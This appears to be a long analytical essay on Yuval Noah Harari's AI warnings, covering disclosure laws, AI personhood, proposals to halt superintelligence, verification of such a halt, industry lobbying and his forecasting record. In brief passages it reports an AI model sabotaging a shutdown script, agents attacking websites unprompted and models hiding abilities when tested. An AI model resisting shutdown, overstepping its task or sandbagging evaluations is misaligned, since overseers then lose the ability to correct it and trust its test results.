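- They should also forbid AI to form harmful relationships with people. This comes from the same lecture.
- Leaders must decide whether their countries will recognise AIs as legal persons and, if not, how they will prevent it. He put this to them as a question in Davos in January 2026, in a speech that Digital Watch transcribed.
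- Companies should use existing AI for purposes such as medicine and transport, and should not race to superintelligence. He told Ressa this in London on 5 October, according to The Nerve.

Harari presumably opposes AI personhood, since all his examples at Davos were of dangers, but he raised it there as a question, not as a demand that governments refuse it. When the moderator, the neuroscientist Irene Tracey, asked what he thought of giving AI legal rights, he talked about language instead.

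Harari's position on a pause has changed. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months, which none of the leading laboratories did. In an essay that month, he and two others called for "buying time" but, as Mollman (2023) noted, offered no specific ideas for laws. He later told Ressa that he was not advocating a pause.

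At a United Nations summit in Geneva in July, Harari proposed prison sentences of up to 20 years for developers who create bots and let them operate unchecked, and a minimum that AI companies would have to invest in safety, according to *'Sapiens' author Yuval Noah Harari warns that A.I. could erode trust* (Vanham and Gordon, 2023). Neither idea appears in the accounts of his Prague talks.

### Why he insists that nothing is inevitable

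The host of the London event summed up Harari's and Ressa's message as "nothing is inevitable", and Harari had made the same point against Musk in August. If superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone does, nobody can blame the people who build it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told The New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". QOSHE's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) treats this remark as a Silicon Valley mantra.

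Some technologies that are possible have not been developed. Scientists have cloned monkeys but, as far as anyone knows, not humans, largely because laws and professional rules forbid it. This precedent is encouraging but weak for AI, because nobody expected to earn hundreds of billions of dollars from human cloning.

A company head can still say truthfully that AI would arrive without him. Suppose five companies are racing to build superintelligence, and if any one dropped out, the other four would carry on and get there only two months later. Each company will conclude that leaving would cost it a fortune and change almost nothing. But if all five stopped together, the race would end, so they could not truthfully say as a group that it would happen anyway.

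Only an outside authority can easily stop all five at once, which is why Harari addresses voters and political leaders. A company head who keeps racing because the others do has an excuse, but he loses it if he also lobbies against a rule that would bind them all.

### Are fake people like fake money?

Harari suggested in The Economist in April 2023 that AI should have to disclose that it is AI. His comparison of fake people to fake money comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom he credits in *Nexus*. In an essay for The Atlantic that May, Dennett called AIs that pass for human "counterfeit people" and said the law should forbid both making them and passing them on. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reprints long extracts from the essay. Harari used the comparison in Geneva two months later (Mollman, 2023, *Tech execs should face '20 years in jail'*). The 20-year sentence he called for is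 also the maximum for forging money under American federal law.

The comparison works well in one respect. A forged banknote harms people who never touch it, because shopkeepers who have seen a few forgeries start to distrust every note. Similarly, if one commenter in ten in an online discussion is a bot, readers can lose some trust in the other nine. Harari said in Geneva that free societies could not survive a general collapse of that trust.

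The history of coins is more complicated, though. *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, an essay on the philosopher John Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, distinguishes coins with too little precious metal from good coins made by someone other than the ruler. The good coins did not necessarily damage trust, but rulers punished their makers for threatening the ruler's power. Rulers also often debased their own coins when they needed money. A law against fake people could likewise protect those in power rather than public trust if it jailed private bot-makers but let governments run convincing personas of their own.

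Dennett's critics also accused him of inconsistency. He had long argued that it makes sense to treat a system as having beliefs and desires if that helps predict its behavior. By that standard, they said, a good enough chatbot is not counterfeit. Danaher's essay replies that being a person takes more than having beliefs, and that an army of obedient agents in the hands of the powerful would be dangerous even if every agent were real.

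The comparison is weak in practice because genuine banknotes carry the security features, whereas Dennett proposed marking the fakes so that phones and computers would detect them. He modelled the mark on the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on many banknotes that stops photocopiers from copying them. A banknote without a watermark is suspect, but something without Dennett's mark could still be fake, because a swindler would use software that leaves the mark out.

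A rule closer to the protection of money would require people to prove that they are human. A state or company could issue each person one digital credential that websites could check without learning the person's name. This would make it hard to run a thousand fake accounts, though not impossible, since people could lend or sell their credentials to machines. The issuer would also gain the power to exclude someone from public debate.

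In an interview quoted by jmason.ie (2026), Dennett, who died in 2024, said a ban "won't be perfect," but he thought stiff penalties would help. That is a reasonable standard, since laws against forgery have never ended it but have kept it rare enough for people to accept cash.

### What must a chatbot disclose?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. This duty took effect even though the EU had postponed other parts of the Act (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*). The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, delayed the rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

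The same article requires users to label deepfakes, and publishers to label AI-written text about matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it and takes responsibility for it. AI companies must also add a software-detectable mark to the text, images, sound and video their systems produce. Systems already on sale in August had until 2 December to comply.

In a common method for marking text, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary writing uses the favoured half about 50% of the time. If 130 of 200 words come from it, anyone with the key can be almost certain that the text is marked, because fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would reach that count by chance. But another AI can remove the mark by rewording the text, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch the marking off. *The Watermarking Era*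 (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text, and that experts reject the claim that such marks make the writing worse.

A company that breaks the transparency rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. Komsitsky (2026) describes the exceptions to the rules as limited. National authorities do most of the enforcement. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) do not bind these authorities but should shape how they apply the rules, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*.

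Other governments have concentrated on AI companions. Four of the main laws compare as follows.

| Law | In force since | When users must learn that it is AI | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | By the first contact, unless it is obvious | Mainly national authorities, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Whenever a reasonable person could be misled, and every three hours for users known to be minors | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
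| New York, AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | At the start, and every three hours | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
| China, rules on human-like AI | 15 July 2026 | By a clear notice, and after two hours of continuous use | Internet regulators, who can order changes or suspend a service |

The United States has no federal equivalent. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls on Congress to pass one in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, which cites Dennett. California has had a narrower law since 2019, which forbids people to use a bot disguised as a human to sell something or influence a vote.

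Harari's proposal goes further than any of these laws. Article 50 of the AI Act applies mainly to companies that build chatbots, and the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Someone who runs 50 invented characters in a forum as a hobby could therefore escape it, and a foreign intelligence service would ignore it.

Harari has also dismissed the free speech objection that Americans are likely to raise. In a New York Times essay reproduced by Picciano in *What Happens When the Bots (and AI) Compete for Your Love?*, he argues that free speech is a human right and that bots do not have it. But a campaigner who sends out a bot has that right, and so do the people who want to read what it writes. A court might treat the bot as the campaigner's tool, a view of AI that Harari rejects. A duty to disclose is therefore easier to defend in court than a ban.

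### Does it help to know?

The European Commission says these duties are meant to reduce the risk of deception and manipulation (*Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). They should reduce deception but may do nothing about manipulation. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans policy arguments written by AI. They told some that the author was an AI, others that it was a human expert, and the rest nothing about the author. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much the arguments persuaded people. Tomaino's participants even yielded more when they thought they were talking to a machine.

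Disclosure does even less to prevent intimacy with AI, because people who use companion apps already know that they are talking to software, as did the volunteers who became attached to an AI in the trials by Kirk and colleagues. Labels are still useful because they protect the trust between people that Harari and Dennett care about. A voter who knows which commenters are machines can at least judge how many citizens hold an opinion.

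### Can a government forbid a harmful relationship?

California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have and publish a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, and to take reasonable steps to keep sexual material from minors. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025. The same day, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the company could show that they would not foreseeably cause certain harms. Newsom said the stricter bill might in effect ban children from using such tools.

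China has come closest to what Harari wants. Its rules forbid companies to manipulate users emotionally or encourage dependence. Companies also may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. A service must let users leave when they want, which would outlaw the guilt-inducing goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in Western apps. Services with a million registered users must pass a security assessment. But the same rules require chatbots to respect the state's official values, so a Chinese companion may still manipulate its user on the government's behalf.

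The EU has no law specifically on AI companions. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit weaknesses such as youth or disability, to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A regulator would have to prove all of that in each case. Data protection law has been quicker to use. In 2025 the Italian regulator fined the maker of Replika €5 million, partly because it had no effective way to keep children out.

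Harari's version would be hard to enforce because an inspector cannot easily tell whether a friendship with a chatbot is "harmful". A blanket ban would also remove the benefits patients got from Therabot. Rules about design are easier to apply. Anybody can check whether an app pleads with users who say goodbye, and Kirk's team showed that developers can turn a model's relationship-seeking up or down. A government could limit relationship-seeking for children and require independent tests. Harari's proposal would work much better if it named such features instead of relationships.

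### Should an AI be a legal person?

A legal person is anything that can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Companies are the usual example, and Harari told his Davos audience that New Zealand had given this status to rivers and India to certain gods. People make the decisions in all these cases, but he said an AI could soon run a bank account or a company without human help. He asked what a small country would do if the United States recognised millions of AIs as legal persons and the companies they ran wanted to trade in the smaller country.

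No country recognises AI in this way, and some American states have ruled it out. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop an AI from owning property, managing a company or marrying. Such laws need no inspectors, because a court can refuse to hear a case that an AI brings. In 2017, however, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider creating a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots. More than 150 experts objected, partly because manufacturers could then blame the robot for damage, and the Commission dropped the idea.

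Refusing personhood may not be enough. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that under American law a person could set up a limited liability company, write a founding agreement that hands every decision to software, and then withdraw. Since 2021 Wyoming has expressly allowed some companies to leave their management to an algorithm. Through such a company, an AI could gain most of the powers Harari described in Davos without being a legal person itself. Governments can close much of this gap by requiring every company to have at least one human director who answers for its actions, as Britain already does.

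A lasting refusal would be unjust if AIs turned out to be able to suffer. Harari said in Davos that there was no evidence that they feel anything. Even if they do, the law could protect them from cruelty without letting them run banks. Refusing for now is also more cautious, because a parliament can grant rights later much more easily than it can take them away from millions of rich companies.

### Who supports a halt to superintelligence?

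In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on dangers from technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. Harari signed it, as did Hinton, Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. In a comment published with the statement, Harari wrote that superintelligence "would likely break the very operating system of human civilization" and that it was unnecessary, because controllable tools could bring the benefits more safely.

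The institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought superhuman AI should be developed only once it was proven safe and controllable, or never. The institute campaigns for that outcome, and most people have probably not thought much about the downsides of a ban. Still, only 5% wanted fast development with little regulation.

Governments have said less. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping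 AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that humans would always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks contained that agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026).

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to turn such phrases into an international agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), he proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will promote the compact when it chairs the G20, the group of the largest economies, in 2027. According to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026), Burnham has indicated that international principles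 should come before a British law, so the compact may delay binding rules at home.

Microsoft has drafted something similar for its own models, though no outsider can enforce it. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that a model would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules. The company was not yet using the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

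All of these plans concern human control, and none would halt the race. A government can sincerely favour human control and still urge its companies to go faster if it believes their assurances that they will keep control of their AI. Harari does not believe those assurances, so such an agreement would satisfy him only if it specified what happens when a company cannot show that its next model is controllable.

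### Could a halt work?

Opponents of a halt usually begin with China, or in Beijing with the United States. If one side stops, the other wins. A treaty could remove that fear if each side expected to catch the other cheating often enough. Suppose a state gains *G* if it cheats and nobody notices, loses *L* if others catch it, and faces a probability *d* of detection. Cheating doesn't pay when

*d* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

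If the gain is 100 and the loss is 300, inspectors would need to catch more than 25% of cheats. If a state thinks superintelligence would let it dominate the world, the gain might be 10,000, and inspectors would need to catch more than 97%. But if Harari is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, *G* is zero or less, and even poor inspections would be enough. The objection from rivalry therefore depends on the winner staying in control, and agreement becomes much easier once both governments doubt that this would happen.

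Inspectors would have some advantages, because large data centres use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space, and a few factories make all the best chips. But developers need fewer and fewer chips to train an equally capable model. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a treaty that capped training at 10²⁶ operations would, after three years, allow models that would take 216 times as many operations to train today. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research into algorithms.

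Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, accept this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They propose a cap of 10²⁴ operations, limits on some research, and monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Universities and small companies own clusters that size, so inspectors would have to visit thousands of ordinary buildings. Governments may also cheat. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the world's largest biological weapons programme.

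A halt could also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so if superintelligence could cure it, a ten-year halt might mean 100 million more deaths. Harari replies that existing AI can do much of this work. That may be true of finding drugs, but nobody knows how much would be left undone. A stronger reply is to compare the risks. A hundred million is 1.25% of the eight billion people alive, so on this simple count a halt would be worth it if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. Christiano and Hinton think the danger is far greater than that, while LeCun would deny that a halt lowers it at all.

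There is also no agreed point at which superintelligence begins. The *Statement on Superintelligence* describes it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks, which an inspector could confirm only after someone had built it. Lawmakers often deal with vague dangers by regulating something measurable, such as drivers' blood alcohol levels. California's law on the most powerful models, SB 53, applies to those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Jared Kaplan, that would leave out most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Tests of what a model can do would be a better trigger for regulation, though models that recognise a test may hide their abilities.

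Harari's dividing line has a similar problem, because "existing AI" now includes models that lead a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. A halt that let companies keep using them this way would slow the race without ending it, so his proposal needs limits on what companies do with today's models as well as on building bigger ones.

### Will technology firms resist?

In Karlín, Harari predicted that technology companies would oppose rules on fake humans and harmful relationships. So far they have mostly accepted rules that require little of them and fought more demanding ones. OpenAI welcomed California's SB 243 when Newsom signed it, but by then amendments had weakened the bill so much that Common Sense Media, the children's charity, had withdrawn its support. Industry groups lobbied hard against the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed.

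The same companies often ask for regulation in general. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. A month later, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

European companies have behaved much like American ones. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to delay the main parts of the AI Act by two years, and they later got most of what they wanted for high-risk systems in the Digital Omnibus. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, calculated that digital companies were spending €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels in 2025.

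In the United States, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict state rules on AI. Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed SB 53, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This support is partly self-interested, because a company that already spends heavily on safety may gain from a law that makes its rivals do the same, but that does not make the law worse.

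The AI industry has not always got its way, despite its money. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on state AI laws that much of the industry had wanted. When Trump ordered his administration that December to challenge state AI laws in court and draft a federal law to override them, he exempted child safety from the planned override. Protecting children from AI companions is therefore the part of Harari's programme most likely to survive the resistance he predicts. A halt to superintelligence would cost the companies far more, and none of the leading ones has offered to stop alone.

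## How good is Harari's record as a forecaster, and what do his critics say?

Harari asks governments to act on a forecast, so the accuracy of his earlier forecasts matters. Few were precise enough to check, and the two clearest were wrong. He predicted that natural epidemics would probably no longer endanger humankind and that robots would probably always obey their masters. He also expected AI to develop far more slowly than it has. His critics are right that he overstates science and simplifies history, but some of them have judged AI's progress less accurately than he has.

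### From obedient machines to disobedient ones

Harari's first book about the future, *Homo Deus*, came out in Hebrew in 2015 and in English in 2016. In it he wrote that algorithms might push so many people out of work that a "useless class" would emerge. He also expected people to hand over their decisions to algorithms that knew them better than they knew themselves. *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari*, a 2022 Current Affairs essay by the neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan, lists some of these decisions, such as whom to marry and which career to choose.

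Harari had also used the chicken comparison in 2015, when he described a new creed, "Dataism", whose followers see every organism as a data processor. They hold that humans are superior to chickens only because humans process more data, so a system that processed still more would be superior to humans. He presented this as other people's belief then, but in Prague he used the comparison as his own warning.

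In a hostile review, *21 lessons in ugly elitism*, Lewis (2018) notes that *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018) treated technology as one of three great dangers, along with climate change and nuclear weapons. Harari wrote in the book that people should fear robots precisely because they would probably never rebel. A dictator with robot soldiers could give any order without worrying that they might refuse.

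After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he began to say nearly the opposite. In spring 2023 he signed the pause letter and published essays on the danger of machines that master language. *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) reports that at a London festival that September he still called AI a tool, though the first that could make decisions by itself. He compared it to an amoeba that could become a T. rex within 10 or 20 years. By the time of *Nexus* (2024) he had dropped the word "tool". Gardels introduces AI as an alien agent in an interview about the book, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*.

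In Tokyo in March 2025, the president of Keio University asked Harari why AI had crowded out the other dangers. He answered that AI develops much faster than biotechnology, and that its great benefits make its threats harder to see than those of nuclear war. Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025) also records his admission that when he wrote *Homo Deus*, he thought such things might be hundreds of years away. Developers were now telling him they could have AGI within five years or even one.

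So Harari had changed both the danger he predicted and when he expected it. In 2015 he feared that people would become economically useless, and in 2018 he feared that a few people would own obedient machines. Since 2023 his main fear has been that nobody will control the machines.

### The Davos speech

Harari had already made most of his Prague warning when he spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. He asked the leaders there to think of AIs as immigrants. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he said that millions of them would arrive at the speed of light without visas, and that some would be useful doctors and teachers. But people who oppose immigration complain that immigrants take jobs, change the local culture and may be disloyal, and Harari said all of this would definitely be true of AIs. He said they would probably be loyal to a company or government in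 the United States or China.

The metaphor makes dependence on foreign AI easy to grasp. It also makes AIs seem more independent than most are, because immigrants have their own plans. Companies run imported AI services, and governments can fine or ban those companies.

Harari used social media as a precedent. He said that bots had acted as persons there for at least a decade, and that anyone who objected should have done something ten years earlier. In another ten years, he said, it would be too late to decide whether AIs should act as persons in courts, churches and financial markets.

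Irene Tracey, the moderator, replied that people still enjoy the Olympics although animals and machines outperform the athletes. Harari thought being outperformed at thinking would be worse, because people define themselves by it. Chess gives some support to Tracey's view. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, yet the largest chess website had more than 200 million registered members by 2025. But people watch chess for pleasure, so its popularity is weaker evidence about work such as accounting, where few people choose whom to hire for that reason.

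### Which of his predictions can anyone check?

A checkable forecast names an outcome that observers could agree on and a date by which it should happen. If the forecaster also gives a probability, anyone can score it with the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy:

score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. One who says only that something "might" happen gives no *p*, and so cannot get a bad score. *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, Reason's review of *Nexus*, complains that "may" and "might" are his favourite words.

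In an April 2023 essay quoted by Econlib, Harari asked readers to imagine what mass-produced political content could do to the 2024 American election. Such content did appear, including phone calls imitating Joe Biden's voice. But Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. Harari had not said what effect he expected, so neither fact proves him right or wrong.

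Six other predictions are more definite, though not all are definite enough.

| Prediction | Made in | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major epidemics will probably endanger humankind only if people create them for some ideology | 2015 | Not borne out | Covid-19 killed millions, and no ideology was behind it |
| There is a 99% chance that telemarketers and insurance underwriters will lose their jobs to algorithms by 2033 | 2015 | Too early to judge | Both occupations still exist |
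| Robots will probably always obey their masters | 2018 | Not borne out | AI agents have broken into websites that nobody told them to attack |
| Cults might form around texts written by AI | April 2023 | Borne out on a small scale | Small online groups share mystical texts from chatbots |
| AI will very likely "eat up" all human culture in the next few years | September 2023 | Too vague | The answer depends on how one measures culture |
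| The AI "amoeba" could become a T. rex in 10 or 20 years | September 2023 | Too vague and too early | No test defines a T. rex, and the period ends between 2033 and 2043 |

Only the prediction about jobs has both a date and a countable outcome. Harari took it from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, and changed its meaning. They had estimated how likely it was that computers *could* do each occupation, perhaps within a decade or two, not how likely employers were to replace the workers by 2033. Sports referees also scored 98%, for example, but Wimbledon kept its umpires when it replaced its line judges with cameras in 2025.

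Harari defended his view of epidemics in the Financial Times in February 2021, arguing that science had made the pandemic manageable and blaming politicians for managing it badly. Vaccines arrived within a year, so this is a fair defence of his claim that humanity was no longer helpless against disease, but not of the prediction in the table.

The claim about culture looks half right if judged by what is published. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that AI was writing about half of new English-language articles on the web. But the claim looks badly wrong if judged by Google's search results, where people had written 86% of the articles that appeared.

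In *Homo Deus* Harari says that his predictions are a way to discuss present choices, and that he would be glad if people chose differently and proved him wrong. This is a sensible aim for a warning, but it lets him count a failed prediction as a success. In London in 2023 he said that people might have "five, 10, 30" years left in control, a range that runs from 2028 to 2053.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed 284 experts for about two decades and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that those who explained everything with one big idea made worse forecasts than those who drew on many. Well-known experts also did worse than obscure ones. Harari is very well known, and his big idea is that shared stories hold societies together. The New Zealand Listener's *Yuval Noah Harari’s Nexus is poorly reasoned, pompous, deliberately provocative blather* (2024) places him in a genre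 called "The One Thing That Explains Everything".

### Does he overstate the science?

Darshana Narayanan checked parts of *Sapiens* with other scientists and found many errors. For example, Harari writes that chimpanzees fight cheetahs, but the two live in different parts of Africa. He probably meant leopards. *Current Affairs* also cites Steven Gunn, Harari's doctoral supervisor at Oxford, who suggested that Harari had escaped expert criticism by asking questions too large for any expert to check.

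He is still careless with numbers. In London in 2023 he said that evolution took hundreds of thousands of years to get from amoebas to dinosaurs, when it took more than a billion. At Davos he overstated the experimental evidence when he said that the last four years had demonstrated that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". In 2025 Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to switch it off before it had finished its tasks. But o3 might do this without any will to live, like Russell's coffee-fetching machine.

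Narayanan's more important objection is to Harari's claim that machines can read people's feelings. During the pandemic he warned that a government could use a biometric bracelet to learn what amuses or angers its wearer. She replied that an old enemy, a new lover and a cup of coffee can all make a heart beat faster, so the pulse alone reveals little. She was probably right about the bracelet, but chatbots don't have to infer feelings from a pulse, because users tell them how they feel.

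Her own judgement of AI has held up less well. In 2022 she accused Harari of promoting a false crisis and quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who thought machines with cognitive autonomy would remain science fiction for the foreseeable future. Four years later, AI agents choose their own steps through tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But she was right to reject Musk's 2020 claim that AI would be vastly smarter than people in under five years.

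In Tokyo, Harari said that he tries to explain academic findings so that a high-school student can follow them. That is a good answer to critics who dislike simple writing, but it doesn't excuse factual mistakes, since a student could follow a passage about leopards as easily as one about cheetahs.

### What did reviewers make of *Nexus*?

Reviews of *Nexus* give only mixed support to the common view that Harari knows history but not AI. Dennis Duncan, in a New York Times review that Tony reprints in the blog post *New Book*, found the historical half rambling and not especially expert, but called the half on AI "a useful, well-informed primer". The historian Niall Ferguson (2025), in *The Doom Nexus*, thought the book's alarm about AI rested on shallow scholarship.

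Australian Book Review's *Out of the loop* (2024) comes closest to the common view. It praises his fresh historical perspective but notes that he sometimes picks examples to suit his argument and leaves out technical advances in understanding AI. The omission matters because whether his fear that nobody will understand AI is justified depends partly on whether researchers can learn to examine its inner workings.

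Harari blames the fall of the Roman Republic on weak information networks. A review in *Reason* replies that good communication also helped to destroy the republic, because Julius Caesar won support in Rome with reports that he sent home quickly from Gaul. The review also accuses Harari of assuming that nobody ever takes countermeasures, which is unfair, since *Nexus* itself describes how email companies nearly eliminated spam. The review adds that companies test their products before release, but this offers little reassurance because a model may behave better in a test than in use.

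### Does he advertise what he attacks?

As Ehl remarked, warning about AI has become fashionable among technology owners as well as intellectuals. A company that says its product could overthrow humanity is also telling investors that the product is powerful. The historian Lee Vinsel calls criticism that repeats such claims "criti-hype".

Harari is open to this charge because he takes his dates from the companies and their founders admire him. Immerwahr (2024) writes in *Yuval Noah Harari’s Apocalyptic Vision* that Silicon Valley reveres him, and that Bill Gates endorsed *Sapiens* and Mark Zuckerberg promoted it. Darshana Narayanan thinks he excuses technology companies by presenting their power as the work of algorithms instead of a business model that politicians could change.

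His best reply is his criticism of the technology companies. He told Mladina in August 2026 that people should fear American technology firms more than killer robots, and in 2023 he proposed taxing large investments in AI to pay for regulation. In Tokyo he said that when he asks developers why they are in such a hurry, they say they can't trust their human competitors, but when he asks whether they can trust the superintelligence they are building, they say yes.

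Listening to the companies has also improved Harari's forecasts, since his own guess in 2015 was centuries. Talk of catastrophe may not distract people from present harms as much as critics fear. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi reported survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks without reducing their concern about bias or misinformation.

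### Can there be language without a speaker?

In "Harari's 2030s", published in August 2026, Žižek agrees with Harari that AI is ending humanity as it has existed since people began to speak. But he doubts that language still works as language when no subject is behind it. He is not surprised that AI could know people better than they know themselves, since everyone has an unconscious, and he wonders whether AI has one too. He predicts that the world of 2030 will surprise Harari's followers as much as everyone else.

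A longer Spanish version of the essay, Žižek's *La década de 2030 según Harari* (2026), adds a point about reality and fiction. The brain has always built its picture of the world from guesses that the senses correct. According to Žižek, technology increasingly plans those guesses for people and may come to act directly on their nerves.

These questions about what AI is are interesting, but they mostly don't affect the forecast. A forged payment order, for example, moves money even if nobody meant it. Harari also concedes part of the point. He said at Davos that an AI can describe love better than any poet, but that its descriptions would still be "just words".

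Mind Matters' *Harari, Humans, Algorithms, and AI*, a Christian theologian's response to the Davos speech, argues that Harari's predictions follow only if human beings are algorithms. The theologian believes that God gave people a creativity that no machine can have, but this is hard to reconcile with the new construction in AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. He is more convincing when he says that an old priest who has prayed and studied all his life offers something that a machine with every relevant book does not. Harari made much the same point at Davos when he said that humanity's place may depend on wisdom that words cannot express.

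### What can a historian add?

The AI researchers Hinton, Russell and Christiano give similar warnings. On technical questions, Harari brings those warnings to more people but adds hardly any evidence. A reader who distrusts him can ignore him but would still have to address their arguments. His own contribution is historical analogy, which is strong when the same cause operates in both the past case and the present one.

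His comparison of social media with early printing is one of the better ones. In *Nexus* he argues that printers helped spread the European witch hunts because frightening books sold well. *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, 2024) studied 553 cities and found that trials became more likely after new editions of a witch-hunting manual appeared nearby. Social media feeds also spread what provokes people, so the two cases share a mechanism.

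At Davos, according to Digital Watch, Harari compared AI to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries whom King Vortigern supposedly invited to defend Britain, and who then took the country for themselves. This analogy is much weaker. The story is partly legend, and ancient DNA points to large numbers of families crossing the North Sea over generations, which looks more like migration than a mercenary revolt.

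Egypt would have given him a better example. Its sultans bought boys as slaves and trained them to be loyal soldiers, called mamluks. In 1250 the mamluks killed their sultan, and they went on to rule for more than 250 years. Like AI companies, the sultans had shaped the servants they came to depend on. But the popes have employed Swiss guards since 1506, and those guards have never seized power. Stories like that of the mamluks prove that armed servants can take over, but to learn how often they do, one would also have to count the guards who stayed loyal.

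Harari is most useful on how slowly societies adapt. In London in 2023, he responded to the common argument that people also feared steam engines and everything turned out well. He said it took a century and a half of failed experiments, including imperialism and Nazism, to learn how to live with industry. He exaggerated when he said these had cost billions of lives, and historians disagree about how far industry caused them. But his point doesn't depend on the number or on any forecast of superintelligence. If laws and schools need decades to adjust and AI changes every few months, even a technology that turns out well could do great harm before they adapt.
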